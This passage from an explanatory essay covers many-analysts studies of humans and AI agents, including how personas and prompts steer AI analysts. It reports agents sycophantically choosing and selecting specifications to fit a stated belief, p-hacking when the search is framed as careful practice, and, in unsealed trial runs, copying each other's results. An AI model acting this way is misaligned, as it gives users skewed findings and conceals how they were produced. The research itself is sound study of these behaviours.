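where SE is the standard error and NSE the nonstandard error. With 25 analysts and the figures above, this comes to 1.94, so nearly all of the disagreement among analysts averages out. The 1.9 from sampling remains however many analysts take part, since they all have the same customers. Seventy analyses of 108 brains still contain only 108 brains. And if most analysts share a bad habit, their average has it too.

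### Whether the teams answered the same question

Perhaps the most important objection to many-analysts studies is that the teams were answering different questions, so their answers could differ without contradicting each other.

The red-card question can be read in at least three ways. The first is whether players with darker skin get more red cards overall. The second is whether they get more than lighter-skinned players in the same position and league. These two questions have different answers if, say, dark-skinned players more often play in defence and defenders get more red cards. The third is whether a referee punishes the same foul more harshly when a dark-skinned player commits it. Most people probably have the third in mind, which is about bias, but Silberzahn and colleagues warned that their data could show only an association, not its cause. Teams that adjusted for position and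 teams that did not may both have done good work on different estimands. Bertran and colleagues make this point about both the red-card and the immigration study.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes the same objection to the immigration study in more detail. The teams had two measures of immigration, or four counting alternative sources, and six measures of support for social policy: jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. Pairing them gives at least 12 different hypotheses. A country can have many foreign-born residents and few new arrivals, or the reverse, and people who worry about competition for housing may feel no differently about pensions. Engzell therefore thinks it would be an overreaction to stop trusting social science because the results were spread out.

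In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke agree that researchers need to specify hypotheses carefully. They add that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, and see what happens. They say they were never looking for the best possible test.

Both sides have a point. The spread makes researchers look less competent than they are, because it counts different readings of a question as disagreement. For someone who receives a single report, however, it is about right. The shop manager would get an answer about units or one about revenue, without knowing that another analyst would have read her question differently. Writing down the estimand before the analysis starts, as Engzell's objection suggests, should remove the variation that comes from vague questions. It will not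 remove all of the variation, since the AI analysts of Bertran and colleagues had a fixed estimand and still reached opposite conclusions.

### How much of the disagreement is real

Another objection is that some of the analyses were poor. An organiser who accepts every submission counts errors as legitimate differences of judgement. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that three avoidable pitfalls contributed to the variability in published many-analysts studies.

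The red-card data contained at least one trap of this kind. The file listed each player's club and league in June 2014, when the organisers obtained the data, but many red cards dated from years earlier, when the player may have been at another club in another country. Adjusting for league sounds sensible, but it uses the wrong league for part of the data. The organisers discussed this limitation in their supplementary material.

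If bad analyses caused most of the spread, the analyses that peers rated highly should agree more closely with one another. Silberzahn and colleagues found that quality ratings did not account for the variation. This counts against the objection only as far as the ratings can be trusted. In the immigration study, four or five other participants anonymously reviewed each team's design, but they worked from a verbal description of the model and variables, so they could notice an unsuitable method but not a mistake in the code.

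The immigration estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, but most lay close to zero. Borjas and Breznau mention that a difference of 0.085 on their standardised scale equals 68 percent of the distance between the 10th and the 90th percentile. The middle 80 percent of the estimates therefore fit into a band about 0.125 wide. Researchers often call an effect of 0.1 on such a scale small, so many of the teams that seem to contradict each other found similarly small effects. A government that asked one team would usually have heard that immigration makes little difference to support for social policy. If it had happened to ask a team in the tails, it would have heard of a larger effect without knowing that the estimate was unusual.

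The design of these studies probably made the results vary less than they would in ordinary research. The immigration teams all started by reproducing a study that had found no effect, and Borjas and Breznau suspect that this pulled their later estimates towards zero. The red-card teams could revise their work after seeing what others thought of it. In both studies the organisers also chose the data, which researchers working alone often choose themselves.

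### Whether analysts find what they believe

Analysts may reach different results because they have different training and habits, or because they are biased towards what they already believe. Silberzahn and colleagues found no clear link between analysts' beliefs and their results. Breznau and colleagues asked every participant, before any analysis, whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, and concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation in outcomes.

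Borjas, an economist at Harvard, and Breznau, who had led the original study, later went back to the same data and came to a different conclusion. They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. The average estimate was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderates and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams, where a positive number means that immigration increases support for social policy. These differences are small. Borjas and Breznau then fitted the model

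AME_rs = α·I_r + controls + error,

where AME_rs is the effect that team r estimated with specification s, I_r is the team's attitude to immigration, and α is the influence of that attitude. The controls were the team's size, its statistical skill, its experience with the topic and the academic disciplines of its members. With these controls, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031 and a p-value of 0.008.

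The original study had missed this, they argue, because its model also controlled for features of each team's analysis, such as the type of regression. If attitudes influence results by influencing the choice of analysis, that control removes the very effect one is looking for, much as controlling for who became a regular after the price change could do in the shop's data. A small invented example with twenty teams shows how it works. Ten of them favour immigration and ten oppose it, and they can measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (net arrivals per year):

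| | Stock measure | Flow measure | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration teams | 8 teams, +0.05 each | 2 teams, −0.05 each | +0.03 |
| Anti-immigration teams | 2 teams, +0.05 each | 8 teams, −0.05 each | −0.03 |

Among teams that use the same measure, attitudes make no difference, so a model that controls for the measure estimates the effect of attitudes as zero. The two camps' averages still differ by 0.06 because they prefer different measures.

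In the real data, Borjas and Breznau identified five decisions that seemed to matter most: whether to combine the survey questions into one score, use the stock or the flow of immigrants, fit a multilevel model (one that allows for differences between countries and years), include all countries, and include the 2016 survey. The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the most negative average results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive. Based on the average result for each combination, the choices accounted for 0.058 of the 0.085 gap, or 68 percent. With a different measure of the teams' attitudes, the share was 54 percent. Both figures may be too high because when only one team used a combination, the average is just that team's own result, which is then attributed to the choices whatever its real cause.

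Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but argued that they are not robust. Their main objection is to the controls for discipline, because some categories contained only one team. A model with a separate term for such a category can match that team's average perfectly, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of attitudes. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. The effect was no longer significant when they coded the disciplines differently, and it also disappeared when they used the original study's outcome measure and weights.

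A blog post with the openly provocative title *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes more of Auspurg and Brüderl's argument. The gap between the camps is close to zero without controls and appears only with the controls for discipline. They write that such a pattern is rare and often signals a badly specified model unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it. Borjas and Breznau's reason for including these controls is that disciplines teach different methods and may also attract people with different politics. Their critics reply that this doesn't explain why a team's discipline would hide the effect. A reader's comment under the post adds that some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to weaken support for the welfare state, so not every supporter of immigration hopes to find a positive estimate.

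In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism. They call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no new evidence that would require a correction. They also point out that they had acknowledged their paper's limits, including the small sample and the use of data collected for another purpose.

Each side had tested its case by running many models on data from the same 71 teams. Borjas and Breznau ran all 883 combinations of the options in their tables, and attitudes had a significant effect in 88 percent of them, at a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant effect in three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Running many specifications protects readers against one arbitrary choice, but somebody still has to choose which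 specifications to run.

The critics have the stronger case. Whether the treatment of the four teams counts as an error depends partly on how the word is defined. Nobody seems to have decided to leave these data out, much as nobody decides to leave out rows that a program drops for a blank field. Error or not, a finding that depends on whether 4 of 71 teams are included is fragile, and so is a comparison that rests on nine anti-immigration teams. Even in the original paper, the simplest version of the test gave a weak result. Moving from one end of the attitude scale to the other changed the estimate by 0.054 with a standard error of 0.029, which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

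Participants' beliefs may still have influenced their estimates. A result indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size is compatible with a modest bias, and participants may have concealed unpopular views because they knew the organisers would see their answers. The argument against controlling for the choice of analysis is also sound, whatever one thinks of the coding. But the data make it unlikely that political attitudes explain most of the disagreement. In Borjas and Breznau's own model, attitudes, discipline, skill, experience and team size together account for only about 7 percent of the variation in the estimates.

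It is also unclear how a bias would get into the results. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers have limited time and stop looking once they have found a result that makes a good story. Someone who expected a negative effect would then stop at a negative estimate and carry on after a positive one, without intending to mislead anyone. The data cannot confirm this because they do not show which models the teams tried and discarded. Alizadeh and colleagues found that their 20 human teams delivered about 1.8 times as many models as their registered plans implied, with no record of why they had added the rest. Nobody assigned the attitudes at random either, so the pro- and anti-immigration teams may have differed in other ways that affected their results. An experimenter can give an AI analyst political views with one sentence in its instructions, but can hardly change a sociologist's views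 for a study.

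## How far AI analysts disagree when nobody steers them

Two copies of the same AI model have more in common than any two sociologists, since they have had the same training and can receive identical data and instructions. They may still analyse a file differently, because a language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a range of likely ones. If one copy starts by removing duplicate accounts and another by plotting weekly sales, their later steps will build on different work.

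A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. At temperature zero it should always pick the likeliest, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Cui and Alexander (2026) tested this in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, using twelve yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine the files, find people reappointed to the same position, calculate a reappointment rate for each government department and year, and fit a regression of that rate on the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, and Gemini Flash 3 and Pro 3. They varied the temperature and how they presented the steps, and ran every combination ten times, for 480 attempts in total.

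The estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign, and setting the temperature to zero did not guarantee identical results. Most slopes were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as in a human's analysis, so the conclusion would usually have been the same. A few attempts could have led to the conclusion that the relationship was significant.

Most of the differences arose before the regression. To identify a reappointment, a program has to sort the records and decide which came first, and different sorting methods broke ties differently. Some programs left out files, and some kept records without an organisation while others dropped them. Few people would think of these as statistical decisions. Cui and Alexander acknowledge that more exact instructions might have prevented some of these differences. Their models also wrote the code in one go, without seeing any results. An agent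 that can look at its output might notice a missing file, though it also has more choices to make.

### 150 agents and one trading dataset

In March 2026, Gao and Xiao tested full agents by running 150 copies of Claude Code, 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents studied trading in SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The data covered every trade and every change in the best quoted prices from 2015 to 2024, about 7 billion rows. Each agent worked in a sealed-off environment because agents in trial runs that weren't sealed off had found and copied each other's results.

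The instructions were neutral. For each of six features of the market, the agent had to propose a measure, estimate its average yearly change and test whether that change differed from zero. A typical agent took 53 minutes and cost about three dollars.

The table gives the results in percent per year. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates, and R² is the share of the variation between agents that one choice accounts for by itself.

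| Feature of the market | Median estimate | Interquartile range | Most important choice | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how unpredictable prices are) | −0.06 | 2.43 | absolute or signed values | 0.17 |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling price) | −6.21 | 0.43 | logarithms or plain values | 0.88 |
| Realised spread (what a dealer keeps of that gap) | 4.75 | 5.28 | how to weight trades | 0.14 |
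| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | dollars or shares | 0.95 |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | logarithms or plain values | 0.21 |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | which measure | 0.62 |

The agents measured trading volume in two ways. Sixty counted shares and typically found that volume fell by 4.6 percent a year, while the others counted dollars and typically found that it rose by 6.1 percent. Both can be true, since the fund's price climbed steeply over the decade and people traded fewer but more expensive shares. Agents that used the same measure hardly differed, with an interquartile range of at most 0.25. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so someone who received only one of these reports would have seen a convincing p-value whether the reported trend was up or down.

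The standard error was also often a poor guide to how much the agents' answers differed on the other questions. On four of the six questions, the interquartile range of their answers was more than three times, and up to 15 times, the typical agent's standard error. In the human study that Gao and Xiao based theirs on, disagreement between teams was roughly as large as the standard error.

A less visible choice affected the estimates of market efficiency. Many agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, which shows how well one price change predicts the next and is zero in an unpredictable market. Some used the signed value and others the absolute value, and the two groups' median estimates were −0.6 and +1.6 percent a year. If an autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, its signed value rises and its absolute value falls, so a reader has to know which version the agent used to interpret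 the direction of the change.

These differences came mostly from the agents' choices, not from mistakes. Agents that made the same choice usually got similar results, which would be surprising if coding errors had caused the spread. Errors may matter more with weaker models. When Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts neutral instructions, their AI auditor rejected 5 percent of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29 percent by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

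### What each model prefers

The agents' choices depended strongly on which model they ran on. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare how much prices vary over longer and shorter intervals. Opus agents also took logarithms much more often. Gao and Xiao found statistically significant differences between the two models' estimates on all six questions, even though the same company makes both models.

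The researchers repeated the experiment with 35 Codex agents from OpenAI, running on GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. The two companies' models nearly agreed where the question left little doubt about what to measure, and both put the change in the quoted spread at −6.2 percent a year. For volume, the interquartile range shrank from 10.7 among the Claude agents to 1.7 among the Codex agents, 34 of which measured volume in shares. The remaining Codex agent used dollars and found a rise of 5.8 percent, much like the Claude agents that had used dollars. The result depended on the measure as much as before, but the Codex agents' estimates varied little because nearly all of them chose the same measure.

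Some preferences are common to models from different companies. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line through the yearly, monthly or daily values. None worked with relative changes from one period to the next, as 58 percent of teams in the human finance study did. Gao and Xiao suspected that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, had favoured trend lines.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions and data that 164 human teams had received, covering 720 million trades in futures on a European share index. The model wrote code from a description of the data, and the researchers ran it on their own computers. On market efficiency, every AI analysis used a trend line, compared with 36 percent of the human ones. No AI analysis removed or capped outliers, and almost none used daily data, while about a third of the human analyses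 did each.

How uniform the AI results were depends on which estimates are compared. Huang and colleagues reduced every analysis to its main choices and compared the estimates that those choices imply. These estimates varied far less among the AI analysts than among the human ones on all six questions, and the AI interquartile range was zero on two. The estimates that the AI analysts originally reported were less uniform. Their interquartile range was smaller than the human one on three questions, about the same on one and larger on two. Apparently, analysts that agree on the main choices can still differ in details of the code that the first comparison leaves out.

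In the study's title, "errors" means differences from the human teams. Menkveld (2026) admits in *AI "Errors"*, a blog post on the study, that this standard is debatable. The AI analysts probably did better in one respect, because GPT-5.2 avoided averaging daily relative changes and scaling the result up to a year. That method can severely bias the estimate, and such choices led to some human estimates below −100,000 percent a year. A preference that many copies share may therefore be sensible, but their agreement doesn't show that it is.

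### The immigration question again

Alizadeh and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how much AI analysts vary. They asked Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times from the original survey data, with no memory of earlier runs, and each time wrote a plan, the code, a table of estimates and a conclusion. The agents could search the web and install software.

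Claude Code produced 1,058 models, between 14 and 107 per run. Codex produced 359, between 2 and 58 per run, which is close to the 342 from the 20 human teams in the comparison. Both agents reached conclusions close to the human ones. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3, compared with 8 of 72 human teams.

The estimates were similar too. Both agents' estimates averaged −0.008 across runs on the standardised scale, compared with −0.001 for human teams with middling views on immigration. Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the full distributions of estimates for each kind of social policy. On jobs, unemployment, income differences and pensions, they detected only one difference from the human teams, for Codex on pensions. Both agents differed from the human teams when they combined the policies into one score, and Claude Code also differed on housing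 and health. Failing to detect a difference with 20 runs and 20 teams is fairly weak evidence that there is none. Some of the agreement may also come from the agents knowing the published result, since the human study is well known and they had web access.

The agents made different analytic choices from the human teams to reach these estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues coded 174 decisions for every model and measured the overlap between two models as the number of decisions found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. No agent's model matched a human one on every decision. The median overlap with human models was 0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex. Claude Code's main analysis typically included both the stock and the flow of immigrants in the same model, which none of the 342 human models did. The agents' choices of countries also varied less. Eastern Europe was included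 in 10 percent of Claude Code's runs and 5 percent of Codex's, compared with 25 percent of the human teams' analyses.

These agents varied as much as people in the number and range of models they used, and Claude Code varied more. But many of those models were variations within a single run, which often repeated checks around one preferred analysis. Codex's models were also more alike than the human ones, with a median overlap of 0.70 compared with about 0.45. Variation within a run is less of a problem for the reader, provided the report shows it, because a manager who gets 50 estimates instead of one can see whether they agree.

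### When the AI also produces the data

In all these studies, the agents started from existing numbers. Companies and researchers also use language models to turn text into data, for example by labelling customer messages as complaints about price. The analyst, human or AI, then treats the labels as measurements.

Suppose the online shop receives 1,000 messages from regions where the price rose and 1,000 from regions where it did not. In each group, 200 really are complaints about price. The model labels all of those correctly. But many of the other messages in the first group mention the new price in passing, and the model wrongly labels 10 percent of them as complaints, compared with 2 percent in the second group. The counts are then

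200 + 0.10 × 800 = 280 and 200 + 0.02 × 800 = 216.

The share of complaints seems to be 28 percent where the price rose and 21.6 percent elsewhere, a difference with a p-value of about 0.001. The true difference is zero, and the model got 95 percent of the labels right. Rerunning the regression would not reveal the problem, nor would relabelling the messages with the same model if it repeated the same mistake.

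Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and various prompts, and collected 13 million labels. They used these to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The conclusions were wrong for about 31 percent of hypotheses with the largest models and about half with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some models classifying ideology.

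Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. A conclusion counted as wrong if it fell on the other side of the significance threshold, and the error rate approached 70 percent for p-values near 0.05, where changing a few labels is enough to cross that threshold. Newer models may also label more accurately than those tested in 2025, although Baumann and colleagues found that accuracy explained only a small part of the risk.

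The wording of the prompt accounted for even less, under 1 percent of the explained variation in risk. Yet a researcher who picked among the models and a few paraphrased prompts could have obtained a false significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect. Both findings can hold because switching models or wordings changed enough labels to change individual results, even though no wording was reliably safer than the others. Using 100 human labels and no AI labels kept false positives to around 10 percent, but it missed more real effects.

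### Why repeated runs can agree for the wrong reason

If the answer depends on which run a person gets, the obvious precaution is to run the analysis several times, as Cui and Alexander recommend. This works when a model's runs differ in the choices that matter, but in Gao and Xiao's volume question they did not.

Imagine drawing five runs at random from their Claude agents, 60 percent of which measured volume in dollars and 40 percent in shares. The chance of seeing both answers is

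1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.91.

Most people who did this would learn that the result depends on a choice. With the Codex agents, given the same data and question, the chance that all five measure volume in shares is (34/35)⁵, or about 87 percent. The user would then see five independent analyses find a statistically significant fall in volume. That agreement reflects Codex's tendency to count shares and is not evidence that the choice of measure doesn't affect the result.

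The same problem limits what averaging can do. The formula √(SE² + NSE²/n) assumed independent analysts, but copies of one model share part of their deviation. If B² is the variance between models and W² the variance between runs of the same model, so that NSE² = B² + W², then the average of n runs of one model has a total error of

√(SE² + B² + W²/n).

More runs reduce only the last term. The manager's standard error and nonstandard error are both 1.9. If three quarters of the variance between analysts lies between models, the total error with 25 runs of one model is about 2.5. But the manager would calculate a total error of 1.9, because she can observe only the variation between her own runs. If the average of the runs is still −4.1 percent, she would report an interval from −7.8 to −0.4 percent when it should run from about −9.0 to +0.8. The three-quarters share is invented, though Gao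 and Xiao find that much of the disagreement lies between models.

Using models from several companies helps to expose B, and both pairs of researchers favour mixing models. Mixing doesn't expose a habit that all the models share, such as the trend lines that Claude and GPT agents both preferred. Specifying the method in more detail doesn't help to find out how much the method matters, either. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around that team's result, although other human teams had got quite different results.

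The percentages in these experiments apply to particular model versions, and a new version may well make different choices. But newer models still seem to differ on which choices are defensible. Gao and Xiao assessed ten published papers with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, then had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the assessment. The overall verdicts matched on only six papers.

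## How instructions and stated beliefs steer the choice of analysis

The agents compared so far worked from neutral instructions, but people's instructions are seldom neutral. The shop manager might mention that she always expected the price rise to backfire, or that the board would like evidence that it did. Steering means changing an analyst's choices or conclusions through such remarks while the data stay the same.

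Language models are known to be prone to sycophancy, the tendency to fit an answer to what the user seems to believe or want. This may come partly from training. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) explains that developers train models to give answers that human evaluators rate highly, and that evaluators may prefer answers that match their expectations. Most research on sycophancy concerns opinions, advice and factual answers. Data analysis gives a model more room for sycophancy, because even a model that would never misstate a number can choose a specification that produces a different one.

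### A stated belief

The weakest push is to tell the agent what it believes and otherwise ask for good work. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested this on four questions about which published research disagrees:

- whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, using the international survey that Breznau's 73 teams had analysed;
- whether coffee affects health, using a US health survey of adults;
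- whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, using answers from about 51,000 US high-school students;
- whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index, using 5,912 participants in a microbiome project.

Each question had two opposing personas, which are short descriptions of a character for the model to adopt. One immigration persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws, worried about the cost to welfare systems and thought that existing evidence generally showed immigration undermining support for redistribution. The other wanted the laws relaxed and thought that immigration might even increase that support. The coffee personas also disagreed about the direction of the effect. For social media and gut bacteria, one persona believed there was an effect and the other doubted it. No persona asked for a particular result, and all of them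 ended with the same request to analyse the data "rigorously using your best statistical judgment".

The agents were copies of Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and could see the results of all earlier rounds. After the tenth round, it had to pick one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents per persona on each question, or 160 in total. A separate AI reviewer checked the final analyses, and they kept the 137 agents whose analysis it judged free of major errors.

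On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposite results. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, which means that if the share of immigrants in a country rises from 10 to 11 percent, their estimates of the change in support for welfare differ by 2 percentage points. This gap is wider than the 95 percent confidence interval of a typical single analysis, which spans about 0.014, and about twelve times the size of the median estimate among all specifications that passed review, −0.0017. A reader of one report could not have told from its interval what an agent with the other belief had found.

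The corresponding gap among 42 human teams was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72 percent as large. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by whether they expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, which isn't quite the same as their attitude to immigration law. Critics also dispute that ideology influenced the human results at all. The agent camps differed much more than the human camps in how certain their results looked. A Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and it counts as significant beyond about 2 in either direction. The camps' average Z statistics differed by 5.7 among agents and by 0.6 among people.

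The two groups of agents might have been emphasising different real patterns in the survey. To test how much they could disagree without a real pattern, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that only chance links between immigration and attitudes remained. New agents with the same opposing beliefs still came to opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. That gap must come from how the agents chose among chance patterns.

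The other three questions produced similar results. Agents with the pro-coffee persona reported more positive health effects than those with the anti-coffee persona, and believers reported larger effects of social media and gut bacteria than sceptics did. Miao and colleagues also repeated the immigration experiment with OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4, and again found a gap. In another version, they fixed the estimand by having every agent estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on one combined score of support. The two camps still diverged, although they could no longer choose between stock and flow or between jobs and pensions. So even if human teams disagreed because they answered different questions, that can't explain away the disagreement between these agents.

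### Where the agents looked and what they reported

Human many-analysts studies usually record only what each team submits. The agents' sessions also contained the specifications they tried but did not report, so Miao and colleagues could separate a belief's effect on which specifications an agent tries (exploration) from its effect on which of those it reports (selection).

They took the average estimate of each camp in every round and followed the gap between the camps. If G₁ is the gap in round 1, G₁₀ the gap in round 10 and G_f the gap between the reported results, then

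G_f = G₁ + (G₁₀ − G₁) + (G_f − G₁₀).

The first bracket is the contribution of exploration and the second that of selection. Here is how it would work with invented figures for the online shop, where one group of agents expects the higher price to drive customers away and another expects customers to hardly notice it:

| | Expecting harm | Expecting little harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate in round 1 | −2.1% | −2.0% | 0.1 |
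| Average estimate in round 10 | −3.0% | −1.0% | 2.0 |
| Average reported estimate | −4.1% | −0.6% | 3.5 |

Exploration adds 1.9 points to the gap and selection adds 1.5.

In the real experiment, the gap between the two camps' answers was close to zero in round 1 on all four questions. It widened over the later rounds, and again when the agents picked their main finding. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on every question. The near-zero start is perhaps the most informative result in the study, because the agents already had their beliefs when they designed their first ten specifications. Those beliefs started to matter once the agents had seen results and could respond to them.

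In excerpts from two sessions, agents with opposing beliefs about immigration fitted simple models that pooled all countries, and both got small, mostly negative estimates of the association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded that the models consistently showed less support for welfare where there was more immigration. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted the estimates, and that it would next compare each country with itself over time. Many statisticians would approve of that step, but the anti-immigration agent had as much reason to take it and did not, apparently because it already had the result it expected.

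The method the pro-immigration agent moved towards didn't reliably favour its side, either. Among the specifications that passed review, those that compared countries with themselves over time were somewhat more likely to give negative estimates. An agent can steer its results without knowing which methods favour its side, as long as it keeps trying specifications after an unfavourable estimate and stops at a favourable one. Borjas and Breznau had suspected human researchers of doing the same.

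Some of the agents' choices were related to their beliefs. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants were much more likely to give a negative estimate, and those that used the flow were more likely to give a positive one. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using a flow measure and 0.62 times the odds of using a stock measure. Across all the recorded options, those that pro-immigration agents used more often tended to give more positive results, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The two camps' choices still overlapped a great deal. Both used stocks and flows, and no single choice was enough to identify an agent's camp.

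Miao and colleagues conclude that a stated belief is enough to make agents diverge, without any instruction to hack the analysis. The wording of the personas contained no such instruction, but the setup gave agents many opportunities to act on the belief. Each agent had to fit 100 specifications, varying its measures, samples and controls, and then choose one. Its persona told it to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible and important, and at the start of every round the instructions told it to recall its perspective on the question. A user who mentions a belief once and asks for one analysis gives an agent far fewer opportunities to act on it.

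### Hints and requests

Bertran and colleagues compared, within one experiment, prompts that pushed the AI analysts with different strengths. They used the red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take over a task, and US election surveys. For the programming trial, they reversed the direction of the original study's hypothesis. They used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their declared ideology more closely. The analysts were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, and each had to report whether the data supported the hypothesis.

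Each analyst received one of five sets of instructions:

- a neutral description of the task;
- a description of the hypothesis as implausible;
- a description of the hypothesis as plausible;
- a prompt to find specifications that support the hypothesis, within conventional practice;
- open encouragement to explore the data in the style of p-hacking.

With three datasets and four models, this makes 60 combinations, and the 4,946 runs come to about 82 for each.

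Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible only modestly changed how often the analysts found support for it. The instructions to look for support had a much larger effect. Bertran and colleagues note that this matches the red-card study's finding for human analysts. A user's hint that a hypothesis is implausible gives the analyst an opinion to weigh, whereas a persona tells the analyst that the opinion is its own.

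In their version of the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues similarly told Claude Code and Codex to explore other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. The agents changed their methods a good deal. Claude Code's use of ordinary linear regression, for example, fell from 60 to 22 percent of its models. The estimates changed much less. The share that were significant and negative rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent for Claude Code and from 23.4 to 24.7 percent for Codex, and both increases could easily be due to chance. Claude Code's written verdicts, however, changed greatly.

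Those percentages cover every model an agent submitted. If an agent fits fifty models and bases its conclusion on the three most convenient, the average over all fifty hardly changes. The percentages therefore show that the request had little effect on exploration, but they would not reflect most of the explicitly requested selection.

A user can also ask outright for a significant result. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, which Balani and Panda (2026) summarise in *Reporting Under Pressure*. Asher and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, so a significant estimate would be suspicious. They varied how they presented the research and raised the pressure for significance over four levels. The agents' estimates were stable under ordinary instructions. When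 asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct.

This is reassuring because an impatient or careless user is most likely to make a direct request. It does not protect against the kind of steering Miao and colleagues studied, because an agent that is told only about a belief has no improper request to refuse.

### Open encouragement to search

In Asher and colleagues' experiment, whether the agents refused depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers presented the same search through specifications as careful statistical practice, both agents stopped refusing, systematically tried many specifications and reported inflated estimates. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the estimates were more inflated where the original study's design left the analyst more freedom.

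One would expect that pattern if the agents searched honestly among real options. An agent comparing two randomly assigned groups on one prespecified outcome can vary the controls and little else, so its estimates will stay close together. With a survey of thirty countries, it can also vary the countries, years, measures and model, as the immigration teams did. An honest agent can only report estimates that some specification produces, so the same instruction does more harm when the data allow a wider range of estimates.

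Bertran and colleagues' strongest instruction encouraged analysts to p-hack. Compared with telling analysts that the hypothesis was implausible, it raised the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis by 34 percentage points in the election surveys and by 66 points in the programming trial. The share rose for all four models. Because the two plausibility hints differed only modestly in their effects, most of the increase must come from the encouragement to p-hack.

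The programming data showed the largest gap even though they came from a randomised trial. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that freer designs are easier to steer, because Asher and colleagues measured how far the estimates moved, while Bertran and colleagues counted how often the conclusion changed. A small movement can change many conclusions when the evidence starts out near the line between "supported" and "not supported". Bertran and colleagues think the gaps differ because the underlying effects differ in strength. Their analysts also had to clean the data, choose controls and decide how to calculate the uncertainty, even though the trial was randomised.

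The AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs with either confirmation-seeking instruction, compared with 21 to 23 percent of the others. But the instructions also shifted the results among the analyses it accepted, so a reader could receive a steered analysis with no error serious enough to justify rejecting it.

The finished code doesn't show the instructions the AI received, so Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data. That would reveal the attempts to steer the analysis in their own experiment, which were all in the prompts. Publishing prompts helps less when a user runs the agent several times, mentions the result they hope for in an earlier conversation, or shares only the session that turned out well.

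### Why a stated belief moved some agents and not others

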